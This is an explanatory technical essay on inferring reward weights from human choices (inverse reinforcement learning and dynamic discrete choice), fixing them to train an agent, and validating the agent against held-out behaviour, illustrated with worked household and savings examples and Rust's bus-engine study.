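# Fixing Reward Weights Inferred from Human Preferences and Validating Them against Behaviour

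## Reward functions, policies and the three-step procedure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize the total of a numerical score, called the reward. Programmers usually write the rule for the score themselves. The rule for chess is simple: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Writing a rule for driving or running a household is harder, because people trade off several goals and mostly cannot say how much weight they give each one. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that they can drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward for driving well. A researcher can instead infer the weights from people's choices, use them to set the agent's reward, then let the agent act for many periods and check whether it behaves as the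 people do.

Economists and computer scientists developed the inference step separately. The economists' version, dynamic discrete choice, dates from the 1980s and estimates preferences from sequences of choices by forward-looking people. The computer scientists' version, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from observed behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced it under that name, though *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to Rudolf Kálmán in 1964. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and finds that they arrived at very similar equations.

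### A repeated choice as a Markov decision process

An invented household has to eat every evening. The state, *s*, is whether its cupboard is stocked or bare. The actions, *a*, are walking to the shop, ordering a delivery and doing nothing. If the cupboard is stocked, or the household restocks it tonight, it has a one-in-four chance of being bare tomorrow evening. If it is bare and the household does nothing, it is certain to be bare tomorrow. These chances of reaching each next state, *s'*, are the transition probabilities, $p(s'|s,a)$. A policy, $\pi(a|s)$, is the probability of each action in each state. "Order when the cupboard is bare, otherwise do nothing" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin every night.

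The reward function $r(s,a)$ gives a number to each action in each situation. Since tonight's action affects tomorrow's cupboard, the household also needs some way to compare rewards at different dates. The discount factor, $\gamma$, is how much a reward one period later counts relative to the same reward now. At $\gamma = 0.9$ per day, a reward a week off counts for a little under half. The value of a policy is the discounted total that the household can expect from following it:

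$$V_\pi(s) = E_\pi\left[\,r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2,a_2) + \dots \mid s_0 = s\,\right]$$

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A modeller can relax this assumption by including more history in the state, but this quickly increases the computation required. As Rawat and Rust point out, a grid with *N* levels for each of *d* variables has $N^d$ states.

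The highest value the household can reach from each state satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')\, \right]$$

In words, a state is worth the best available sum of tonight's reward and the discounted worth of wherever tonight's action leads.

### Weights as rates of exchange

So far the reward is just a number for each state and action. To say anything about what matters to the household, a researcher breaks it into features, measurable aspects of an outcome. Here they are the delivery fee, the minutes lost and whether anyone misses dinner. The simplest assumption is that the reward is linear in the features:

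$$r(s,a) = w \cdot f(s,a) = w_1 f_1(s,a) + w_2 f_2(s,a) + w_3 f_3(s,a)$$

The numbers *w* are the reward weights. Suppose they are −1 per pound, −0.2 per minute and −4 per missed dinner. On an evening when the cupboard is bare, the options then compare like this:

| Action | Fee (£) | Minutes | Dinners missed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the shop | 0 | 40 | 0 | −8 |
| Order a delivery | 4 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
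| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | −4 |

A weight means little except in ratio to the others, because doubling all three leaves the best policy unchanged. Weights of −0.2 per minute and −1 per pound imply that this household would swap time for money at 20p a minute, or £12 an hour.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimated such rates from twelve weeks of GPS data on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and turns of each kind. They converted the weights into seconds of driving, so the weight on a turn is the extra driving time a driver would accept to avoid it. Each additional road segment carried a penalty equal to 1.4 seconds of driving, which counts against routes made up of many short streets.

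Linearity also makes it easy to separate a policy's value into weights and feature totals. The weights are constants, so they come outside the expectation, and Abbeel and Ng write the value as $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ holds the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy. If the household starts with a stocked cupboard, orders whenever the cupboard is empty and has $\gamma = 0.9$, its expected discounted totals are £9 in fees, 11.25 minutes and no missed dinners. Multiplying each total by its weight and adding the results gives a value of −11.25.

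A linear reward counts a third missed dinner in a row no more than the first unless someone adds a feature for it, and it gives no weight to a consideration that is missing from the features. On a set of metropolitan areas, Barnes and colleagues reproduced 45.5% of drives exactly with a linear reward and 50.3% with one that combined a neural network and a sparse linear term. However, the combined reward no longer yields a short list of exchange rates that a person could read.

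### From reward to behaviour and back

Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward as given and seeks the policy. For the household one can do this by hand. Looking at tonight alone, doing nothing is the best response to a bare cupboard, since −4 beats −5. But a bare cupboard stays bare, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ a household that never restocks faces a value of −40. Ordering whenever the cupboard is bare brings that to −16.25, and no policy does better. (Ordering wins for any discount factor above about 0.27. Below that, the household goes hungry.)

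Larger problems need a computer, and very large ones need learning from samples. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state. After each action, it moves that action's estimate a little towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts this with exact methods, which update every state at each sweep. Sampling works on problems too large for such sweeps, but it gives weaker guarantees that the agent will find the best policy.

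Inverse reinforcement learning starts from known behaviour and infers the reward. Suppose an observer sees the household order a delivery every time the cupboard is bare. Ordering and walking lead to the same chances for tomorrow, so the choice depends only on today's time and money. The observer can infer that the household values 35 minutes at more than £4, or about 11p a minute or more, but cannot narrow the value down to 20p. Usually many sets of weights fit the same behaviour, so every method of inference needs some further assumption to choose among them.

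### The three steps

Putting the inverse problem before the forward one gives the procedure:

1. Infer the weights. From a record of the states people faced and the actions they took, estimate $\hat{w}$.
2. Fix the weights. Make $\hat{w} \cdot f(s,a)$ the agent's reward and train the agent until its policy settles. The weights stay put during training, whatever the agent does.
3. Compare. Let the trained agent act on its own for many periods, producing a sequence of states and actions known as a rollout, and set it beside what people did. The human record for this step should be held-out data, meaning observations that played no part in the estimation.

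Many inverse methods contain a loop that resembles this procedure. Abbeel and Ng, for instance, guess some weights, train an agent on them, compare its feature totals with the expert's, and revise the guess. While the weights are still being revised to improve the match, a closer match shows only a better fit, so the comparison becomes a test only after the weights are fixed.

Barnes and colleagues carried out nearly the full procedure at the scale of a commercial service. They inferred a reward from trips that people navigated with Google Maps, on a road network with about 200 million states. They computed the reward of every road segment once and stored it in a database, which a fast search uses to find the highest-reward route for each new request. The resulting routes exactly matched the ones people drove in 49.6% of cases worldwide, compared with 42.8% for a hand-designed rule based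 on travel time plus penalties. They used a search algorithm instead of an agent that learns by trial and error, but the stored reward serves the same purpose as fixed weights.

### Predicting people and serving them

Ng and Russell had two uses in mind for an inferred reward: finding out what a natural system optimises and acquiring skilled behaviour. Rawat traces these uses to two research cultures, one aimed at understanding the world and the other at acting in it. When the reward is inferred from human choices, the two uses are predicting what people will do and building an agent that serves them. Ziebart and colleagues wanted to use a single set of weights for both, to forecast where a driver would go and to recommend routes.

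The aims of predicting people's behaviour and helping them conflict when people make mistakes. Suppose a driver keeps to a familiar road out of habit although a parallel road is quicker. A model meant for prediction should also choose the familiar road, so it becomes more accurate if the estimation turns the habit into a reward bonus for familiar streets. In an agent meant to help, the same bonus is a fault because the agent will seek to repeat the driver's mistake.

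Modelling a human limitation can make predictions more accurate. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. A standard method, which assumes that people plan over the whole future, correctly predicted 54.9% of actions in held-out crossings. Letting the planning depth be short and vary with the situation raised this to 64.7%, and raised accuracy on the highway from 62.9% to 71.8%. A model for predicting pedestrians should therefore include their short foresight, whereas an assistant helping someone cross the road would need to combine the person's goals with a longer view of the traffic.

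An agent can also sometimes serve people well without knowing the true weights. Abbeel and Ng prove that if the agent's feature totals come within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, then its value comes within $\epsilon$ of the expert's under the true weights, whatever those are, so long as the reward is linear in the features and the weights are bounded in size. The guarantee holds even if their algorithm never finds the true weights. But it only ensures that the agent does about as well as the person in the environment where the person acted, so it doesn't cover an agent that is supposed to improve on its user. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) has the more ambitious goal of learning a reward such that an agent "better serves the human's interests" the more of it the agent collects. For that, the weights must be right, at least in every respect that affects which policy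 is best.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) define a wrong reward as acceptable for a given use if it leads to the same output as the true reward. Someone who only needs the best policy can therefore tolerate any error that leaves that policy unchanged, but some of these errors would mislead someone who wants to know how many pounds a household would pay to avoid a longer walk.

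### What a match might support

If the agent's rollouts resemble the human record, the most modest conclusion is that the agent predicts the behaviour of similar people in the same environment. Even this conclusion requires comparison with a baseline. On 7,403 held-out taxi trips, the most likely routes under the weights of Ziebart and colleagues shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes drivers took. The figure for a model that chose the fastest route was 72.4%, so most of the agreement could be achieved without learning any weights from drivers.

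Local agreement also does not require a reward function. In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) used behavioural cloning, which trained simulated households to copy recorded behaviour directly. The simulated and observed distributions of household consumption overlapped by 94.9%. The households' decision rule contained no preference weights, so a match of this kind cannot by itself be evidence for them.

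A stronger claim is that the agent still predicts behaviour after prices, rules or transition probabilities change. This is the usual argument for inferring a reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) argues that a copied policy can fail in a new environment, whereas a reward lets the agent make a new plan. Economists estimate preferences for the same reason. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been among the world's highest and have varied little. There was almost no data on how Danes buy cars under low taxes, so economists estimated buyers' preferences and used them to simulate a lower tax.

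The invented household shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the delivery fee rises from £4 to £8. A copied policy keeps ordering. An agent that values time at 20p a minute switches to walking, because it now loses 9 points by ordering and 8 by walking. But an agent that values time at 30p a minute keeps ordering, and it also matched the household perfectly before the change. The old record, however long, can't distinguish between the two agents. Rawat and Rust describe the same failure for a self-driving car whose reward is estimated from city driving. If the estimation has confused preferences with the way city traffic moves, the car may do well in town and fail on country roads.

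The strongest claim is that the weights are what people care about. This requires the researcher to be right about how people turn their concerns into actions as well, because, as Kim and colleagues note, different pairs of reward and planning process can generate the same behaviour. In *Understanding electricity consumption behaviour through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cofler, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues (2026) inferred rewards from Italian smart-meter data for the early summers of 2021 to 2023, a period that included the energy crisis and a heatwave. They call the results "model-implied", and this caution seems right. Some groups' rewards shifted in the crisis and then moved back. These households may have briefly cared less about keeping cool, but they may equally have been responding to something the model's variables did not capture.

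A successful prediction after a change narrows the possibilities. If the invented household starts walking once the fee reaches £8, its time is worth between about 11p and 23p a minute. That range still assumes the household knows how long the walk takes.

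## Inferring reward weights from observed choices

A household that always orders a delivery when it runs out of food shows only that it values the 35 minutes saved at more than £4. If it instead walks once for every twenty deliveries, walking must usually be the worse option, but not so much worse that the household never chooses it. A researcher can turn that ratio into a value of time by using a model of how often people choose worse options. Economists and computer scientists mostly use the same model, the softmax choice rule.

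### From random utility to the softmax rule

The economists' derivation starts from random utility, which Daniel McFadden applied to one-off choices in 1973. Each action has a value $Q(s,a)$, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Each action also has a shock $\varepsilon(a)$ that the person sees but the researcher does not. For example, it might be raining, or a neighbour might already be going to the shop. The person takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$.

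To get choice probabilities from this, the researcher has to assume a distribution for the shocks. The usual choice is the Gumbel distribution, in which each action's shock independently falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x/\sigma})$. The noise scale, $\sigma$, sets how large the shocks tend to be. Researchers use the Gumbel distribution mainly because it gives a closed formula for the choice probabilities, while normally distributed shocks, as Rawat and Rust point out, do not.

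Suppose the shock to action *a* is $x$. Then *a* beats another action *b* if $\varepsilon(b)$ is below $x+Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)$. Multiplying the probabilities of beating each rival, and averaging over $x$ with the Gumbel density $g(x)$, gives

$$\pi(a|s)=\int g(x)\prod_{b\neq a}\exp\!\left(-e^{-(x+Q(s,a)-Q(s,b))/\sigma}\right)dx$$

The substitution $u=e^{-x/\sigma}$ reduces this to $\int_0^\infty e^{-uS}\,du=1/S$, where $S$ is the sum of $e^{(Q(s,b)-Q(s,a))/\sigma}$ over all actions *b*, including *a* itself. Rearranging gives the softmax rule:

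$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)}{\sum_b \exp(Q(s,b)/\sigma)}$$

Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, are often easier to work with. Under softmax, the log-odds of *a* against *b* are $(Q(s,a)-Q(s,b))/\sigma$.

For the household, the values of ordering and walking differ only by tonight's reward. Let a pound be worth one point, a minute *v* points, and $\sigma=1$. The log-odds of ordering are then $35v-4$. If the household orders twenty times for each time it walks, the log-odds are about 3, so *v* is about 0.2, or 20p a minute. If it never walked, the fit would keep improving as *v* rose, and there would be no finite best estimate. The estimate of how much the household minds walking therefore depends on its occasional walks, which may or may not be lapses.

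### Looking ahead with shocks still to come

Someone who plans ahead knows that next month they will choose after seeing next month's shocks. A state is therefore worth the expected value of the best sum of value and shock. With Gumbel shocks shifted to have mean zero, this expectation has a simple form, and together with the definition of *Q* it makes up the soft Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\sigma\log\sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma),\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)V(s')$$

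The soft Bellman equation differs from the ordinary one only in replacing the maximum with a log of summed exponentials. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives bounds on the difference. At $\sigma=1$, the soft version exceeds the largest *Q* by at most the logarithm of the number of actions, or 0.69 for two actions. As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, the soft equation becomes the ordinary one. Starting from any guess, each substitution into the right-hand side multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$, so the equation has exactly one solution.

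In a small invented example that can be solved by hand, people's savings are either low or high. Each month they either save, which makes their savings high the next month, or spend, which makes them low. They get a reward of $w_{spend}$ in any month when they spend, plus $w_{safe}$ in any month when their savings are high. Let $\gamma=0.9$ and $\sigma=1$.

High savings add $w_{safe}$ to the value of both actions this month and change nothing else, so $V(\text{high})-V(\text{low})=w_{safe}$. Someone who saves gives up $w_{spend}$ now and gains that difference one month later. Whatever the current state,

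$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{save})}{\pi(\text{spend})}=0.9\,w_{safe}-w_{spend}$$

Suppose people save in 69% of months. The log-odds of saving are then $\log(0.69/0.31)$, or 0.8. This gives one equation for two weights, so the researcher has to assume a value for one of them. Assuming $w_{spend}=1$ gives $w_{safe}=2$.

### The likelihood of a record

Most problems have no such shortcut, and researchers choose the weights that make the whole record most probable. The likelihood of a sequence of states and actions, given its starting state, is

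$$L(w)=\prod_t \pi_w(a_t|s_t)\;p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$$

This product relies on an assumption that Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, calls conditional independence and admits is strong. Given the observed state, each month's shocks are drawn independently of earlier shocks and affect the next state only through the action taken. A saver whose car keeps breaking down for half a year violates this assumption, unless the state includes the car's condition. Under this assumption, the weights appear only in the choice probabilities, so the researcher can estimate the transition probabilities separately.

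For 100 months, 69 of them with saving, and with $w_{spend}$ held at 1, three trial values of $w_{safe}$ compare like this:

| Trial $w_{safe}$ | Log-odds of saving | Predicted share of months with saving | Log-likelihood of the choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 47.5% | −71.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 69.0% | −61.9 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 84.6% | −69.5 |

The three estimators below are different ways to reach the top of this hill when the log-odds have no simple formula.

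### Rust's nested fixed point algorithm

Rust developed the first of them to study the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, Zurcher either kept each bus's engine or replaced it. Rust had ten years of monthly records for 104 buses. The state was the mileage since the last replacement, in 90 bands of 5,000 miles. Keeping an engine had a running cost that rose with mileage, and replacing it had a fixed cost. The shocks stood for things Zurcher knew and Rust did not, such as a full workshop or a driver's report that a bus was running smoothly.

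The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from the mileage records alone. Each month a bus moves up by zero, one or two bands.
2. Guess the weights, here the replacement cost and the rate at which running costs rise.
3. Solve the soft Bellman equation for those weights. This is the inner loop. Its solution is a "fixed point", meaning a set of values that the equation turns back into itself.
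4. Compute the softmax probability of every decision in the record, and add up the logarithms.
5. Change the weights in the direction that raises the total, and go back to step 3. This is the outer loop, and it stops when no change helps.

As a last stage, Rust used these estimates to start a joint search over the weights and the transition probabilities.

The expensive part is having to solve the whole planning problem again for each guess. On a 1980s IBM PC, one solution took about a minute and one full evaluation of the likelihood, on some 16,000 bus-months, took about four. Ninety states are few, though. Rust's solution method involves a number of operations that grows with the cube of the number of states, so ten times as many states means roughly a thousand times the work. (Faster methods exist now. Rawat and Rust cite a 2026 one that avoids the inner loop, with reported speedups of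 up to a thousandfold.)

### The Hotz-Miller estimator

In 1993 the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to skip the inner loop. The point of solving the Bellman equation is to work out what people will do later, which determines what each action is worth now. But the record already shows what people do in each state. So a researcher can estimate those frequencies first and use them as the forecast of future behaviour. For a reward that is linear in the features, Rawat and Rust set out the method in roughly these steps:

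1. Estimate the choice probabilities $\hat\pi(a|s)$ from how often people took each action in each state, and estimate the transition probabilities $\hat p$.
2. For every state and action, compute the expected discounted total of each feature if the person takes that action now and behaves according to $\hat\pi$ afterwards:

$$R(s,a)=f(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'|s,a)\sum_{a'}\hat\pi(a'|s')R(s',a')$$

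3. Do the same for the shocks. When people choose an action *a'*, its shock averages $-\sigma\log\hat\pi(a'|s')$. The average is high for rare actions, because people take them only when something unusual favours them.
4. Write $Q(s,a)=w\cdot R(s,a)+Q_\varepsilon(s,a)$, where $Q_\varepsilon$ is the total from step 3, and find the weights that maximize the softmax likelihood.

In steps 2 and 3, the researcher solves one set of linear equations per feature and one for the shocks, all only once. After that, trying new weights takes almost no computation.

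The savings example shows why this works. People save 69% of the time in either state, so their choice now doesn't change what to expect after next month. Saving therefore adds 0.9 to the discounted total of high-savings months and subtracts 1 from the total for spending. Step 4 then gives the same log-odds as before, $0.9w_{safe}-w_{spend}$, without solving for *V*.

The drawback is that errors in the estimated frequencies carry into every later step. If the record contains only three visits to some state, and people took the same action each time, the raw estimates give the other actions a probability of zero. Step 3 then needs the logarithm of zero, so some smoothing is unavoidable. Kang adds that with many state variables, estimating the transition probabilities becomes as hard as solving the Bellman equation was. In 2002, Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira proposed a partial remedy,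 which is to compute new choice probabilities from the estimated weights, replace the raw frequencies with them, and repeat. If the process converges, it reaches the estimate that Rust's nested loops would have found from the same choices.

### The maximum entropy gradient

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, look for a policy that produces the same feature totals as the people in the data, without assuming any shocks. Usually many policies do, so they pick the most random one to avoid assuming more than the data require. They measure randomness by entropy, $-\sum_a\pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$. "Causal" means that each action may depend on the states seen so far but not on later ones. The earlier method for taxi routes measured the entropy of whole routes instead, which is harmless when a turn always leads to the same street. Where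 outcomes are uncertain, that measure also includes the randomness of the environment, and Rawat and Rust note that this biases the model towards taking risks.

The reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers in this problem, one for each feature total that the policy must match. The solution is the softmax rule with the soft Bellman equation. For a single state, suppose the probabilities $q_a$ maximize $\sum_a q_aQ(s,a)$ plus $\sigma$ times their entropy. Then $Q(s,a)-\sigma\log q_a$ must be the same for every action, so $q_a$ is proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)$.

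To find the weights, the algorithm runs backwards from the last period to compute the policy, then forwards to compute how often that policy reaches each state and action. The forward pass gives the model's feature totals. The direction in which to move the weights is then

$$\nabla_w\log L=\text{observed feature totals}-\text{the model's feature totals}$$

Suppose the savers start with low savings and the current guess is $w_{spend}=1$, $w_{safe}=1$. The model saves in 47.5% of months, which gives an expected discounted total of 4.3 high-savings months. People's total is 6.2, so the difference is positive and $w_{safe}$ goes up. At $w_{safe}=3$ the model's total is 7.6, so the weight comes down. The two totals are equal at $w_{safe}=2$, where the likelihood peaks. Because the problem is convex, the search can't get stuck on a lower peak.

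Allowing randomness also helps with imperfect demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues generated five flawed hovering demonstrations in a helicopter simulator by adding noise to a good controller. They compared their maximum entropy method with an older one, maximum margin planning, which looks for costs that make the demonstration better than every alternative. No costs made the flawed demonstrations optimal, and the controller built from the older method's costs performed badly. The controller built from the maximum entropy costs did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true costs.

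### Circumstances or deliberate mixing

The economists' model and the maximum entropy model therefore share all their formulas. Kang proves that if the reward and discount factor are the same, mean-zero Gumbel shocks of scale 1 lead to the same values, policy and distribution of records as an entropy bonus with coefficient 1, so no amount of data on states and actions can distinguish the two models.

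But they give different explanations for why people spend in 31% of months. The economists assume that people always do what is best for them, and that in those months something the researcher cannot see, such as a broken boiler, made spending best. In the maximum entropy model, read literally, people mix on purpose, as if they found variety in their own behaviour rewarding. Rawat and Rust say it is unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own policy. They mention a result by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay in which entropy represents the effort of finding out about the options, but it covers only one-off choices. Ziebart and colleagues don't need the literal reading, because they also justify their policy as the one with the best worst-case predictions among those that fit the feature totals. That justification requires no assumptions about how people think.

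Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, interprets the randomness as error. It uses the softmax rule with *Q* from the ordinary Bellman equation, so it assumes that people may err now but value the future as if they will never err again. This generally gives different estimates, although the log-odds are the same in the savings example.

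It matters which account is right if the aim is to serve the savers and not just to predict their choices. An assistant that stopped people from spending in those 31% of months would help them if the spending were a mistake, but hurt them if the boiler had really broken.

### Weights from pairwise comparisons

Researchers can also ask people directly which of two outcomes they prefer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game, and asked which was better. Their model of the answers is the softmax rule with two options, where a clip's value is the total reward over its length:

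$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred})=\frac{\exp\sum_t r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t r(s^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t r(s^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which resembles the way chess ratings predict results. With a linear reward, the log-odds of preferring clip 1 are $w$ times the difference in feature totals, so estimating the weights is an ordinary logistic regression. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks instead of a short list of features, but also fitted them by minimizing the negative log-likelihood of the answers.

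Both outcomes are already on the screen, so there is no need to solve a Bellman equation or know the transition probabilities. The formula also has no discount factor, which means assuming that people don't care when events in the clip happen. That is reasonable for a two-second clip, but much less so when the choice is between two descriptions of a person's next ten years.

A questionnaire also lets the researcher choose the options. In the monthly record, spending is always followed by low savings the next month, so the two weights are hard to estimate separately. A questionnaire can describe two years with identical savings, one of which has an extra month of spending paid for by a windfall. If $w_{spend}=1$ and the noise scale is 1, people should prefer that year in 73% of answers. But the noise in questionnaire answers may differ in size from the noise in monthly choices, so a weight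 estimated from one source can't be used in the other's equation without adjustment.

People also make mistakes regardless of how close the options are. Under the plain formula, the chance of a wrong answer falls towards zero as the gap in reward grows. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that 10% of answers are random, so the predicted probability never goes above 95%. Without an assumption like this, a few careless answers to easy questions would pull the estimated rewards closer together.

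### What the researcher assumes

The softmax rule depends only on the ratio of the weights to the noise scale $\sigma$. Doubling every weight and $\sigma$ leaves each probability unchanged, so researchers usually set $\sigma=1$ and measure rewards in units of noise. A known price can convert these units into money. Rust estimated Zurcher's replacement cost at 9.76 units, and the company's average cost of a replacement was $8,062, so one unit was worth about $826.

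The discount factor is usually an assumption too, and it can greatly change the inferred weights. At a monthly discount factor of 0.9999, Rust's estimates imply that each extra 5,000 miles on an engine added about $2 to its monthly running cost. At a discount factor of zero, where Zurcher cares only about the current month, the same records imply about $78. The second figure is higher because someone who ignores the future will pay $8,062 for a new engine only if the old one is very expensive to run this month. The data could help distinguish between the two discount factors in this case because Rust had restricted running costs to rise in a straight line with mileage. A likelihood ratio test rejected the short-sighted model with a p-value of 0.0004. *Was Harold Zurcher myopic after all?* (Ferrall, 2023) found discrepancies in how the original analysis had processed the data, but correcting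 them left the test result essentially unchanged.

With $w_{spend}$ set to 1, the savers' $w_{safe}$ is $1.8/\gamma$. A discount factor of 0.99 would give about 1.8 instead of 2, and 0.5 would give 3.6.

A researcher who doesn't want to restrict the reward to a few features needs another assumption, because choices reveal only differences in value between actions. Usually the researcher picks a reference action and assumes that its reward is known in every state, often zero. Sometimes one action is a natural candidate. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people reading serialized fiction, in which a reader who gives up on the story gets zero reward from then on.

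Kang calls this a normalization and "not a restriction", since it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can fit. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", since a wrong normalization gives wrong rewards and can give wrong predictions for a new environment, even if the model fits the old behaviour perfectly. Both are right, but the second point matters more for interpreting the weights. If a researcher set the reward for saving to zero in both states, the estimates couldn't put any weight on having high savings, however much people valued them.

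The methods above also generally assume that people plan with the true transition probabilities, an assumption economists call rational expectations. Without it, someone who saves a lot may value security highly or may overestimate how likely they are to lose their job.

### How uncertain the weights are

Under the assumptions, the researcher can also use the likelihood to estimate how precise the estimates are. If the log-likelihood falls off steeply on either side of its peak, nearby values fit the data much worse, and the standard error is small. For the savers, each month's choice adds $0.69\times0.31$ to this steepness, measured in the log-odds. With 100 months, the standard error is about 0.22 for the log-odds and about 0.24 for $w_{safe}$, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 1.5 to 2.5. With 10,000 months, the interval would be a tenth as wide. With the Hotz-Miller estimator, the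 standard error also has to account for noise in the first-stage frequencies.

These intervals are calculated with the assumptions held fixed. Rust's estimate of the rise in running costs was 2.6 thousandths per mileage band in his model's units, with a standard error of 0.6. With the discount factor set to zero, the estimate was 70 with a standard error of 11, so the two intervals are far from overlapping.

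A Bayesian analysis can include some of this uncertainty. The researcher multiplies a prior distribution over the weights by the likelihood to get a posterior distribution, which shows how plausible each set of weights is given the data. The posterior rarely has a formula, so Ramachandran and Amir drew samples from it. Suppose a researcher thinks $w_{spend}$ is about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and has no prior opinion about $w_{safe}$. After 100 months the posterior standard deviation of $w_{safe}$ is about 0.6, compared with a standard error of 0.24. More data of the same kind can't bring it below 0.56, because the monthly choices give no information about $w_{spend}$ on its own. The posterior standard deviation seems a better measure of the uncertainty than the standard error, though it depends on where the 0.5 came from.

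Standard errors have also traditionally required a simple formula for the reward, and if the formula is wrong, so are the confidence intervals. Neural networks can fit much more complicated rewards, but they usually come without valid intervals, partly because they smooth the data in ways that bias results. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows how to fit complicated rewards and still get valid intervals.

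They begin by replacing the reward with the logarithm of the choice probabilities, which works when comparing policies in the same environment. For the savers, this replacement reward is −0.37 for saving and −1.17 for spending. Starting from low savings, someone who always saves has a discounted total of −3.7, and someone who always spends has −11.7, a gap of 8 points. With $w_{spend}=1$ and $w_{safe}=2$, the totals are 18 and 10, also 8 points apart. So for comparisons like this one, the researcher needs only the choice and transition probabilities, and can estimate them with flexible machine learning. A correction computed from the data then removes the leading effect of errors in those estimates, which makes ordinary confidence intervals valid in large samples.

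If the researcher adds a normalization, the method also gives intervals for the rewards themselves, including the coefficients on individual features. The normalization can be a reference action or, more generally, a known average reward across actions in each state. van der Laan and colleagues still treat the discount factor as known, set the noise scale to 1 and assume that people follow the softmax rule. Their proofs also require every action to have some minimum probability in every state, so they would not cover a household that never walks to the shop.

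## Holding the weights fixed while the agent trains

After estimating the weights, the researcher holds them fixed and trains an agent on the reward $\hat w\cdot f(s,a)$. Many other reward-learning methods re-estimate the reward throughout training, using the agent's latest behaviour, so the agent has to learn while its reward keeps changing.

### Old values under a new reward

Suppose an agent has learned to save every month, and its value estimates are correct for the savers' weights from the previous section, $w_{spend}=1$ and $w_{safe}=2$, with $\gamma=0.9$. A re-estimate now raises $w_{safe}$ to 2.5. Every future month with high savings is worth 0.5 more than before, so the correct value of having high savings rises by

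$$0.5+0.9\times0.5+0.9^2\times0.5+\dots=\frac{0.5}{1-0.9}=5$$

The reward changed by half a point, but the agent's estimate is now off by 5 points, ten times as much. At $\gamma=0.99$, it would be off by 50 points.

The agent needs many sweeps through the states to correct this. Q-learning moves each estimate towards a target that, after one sweep, contains the new reward for one month and the old estimate for everything later. Each sweep therefore removes only a tenth of the remaining error, which takes 22 sweeps to fall below 0.5. If the reward changes again after ten sweeps, about a third of the original error is still there.

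In a large problem, the agent updates its value estimates for states as it visits them. After a general rise in reward, the estimates for familiar states go up first, and those states look better than the rest only because the agent has visited them recently. An error that was the same in every state would do no harm, since the agent only compares values.

Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping. It makes the target move even in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the estimate for the next state changes as the agent learns. If the reward changes too, the target has "two moving pieces" (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020, *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*). Policy gradient methods, which adjust the action probabilities directly, have this problem too, because they also rely on value estimates, which come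 from earlier versions of the reward and may be far from the current one (Tucker, Gleave and Russell, 2018, *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*). Still, Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods because they expected them to work better with a changing reward. The only training setting they adjusted was the entropy bonus in the robotics tasks, since an agent that has settled into one way of acting may explore too little when the reward changes.

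### GAIL and AIRL

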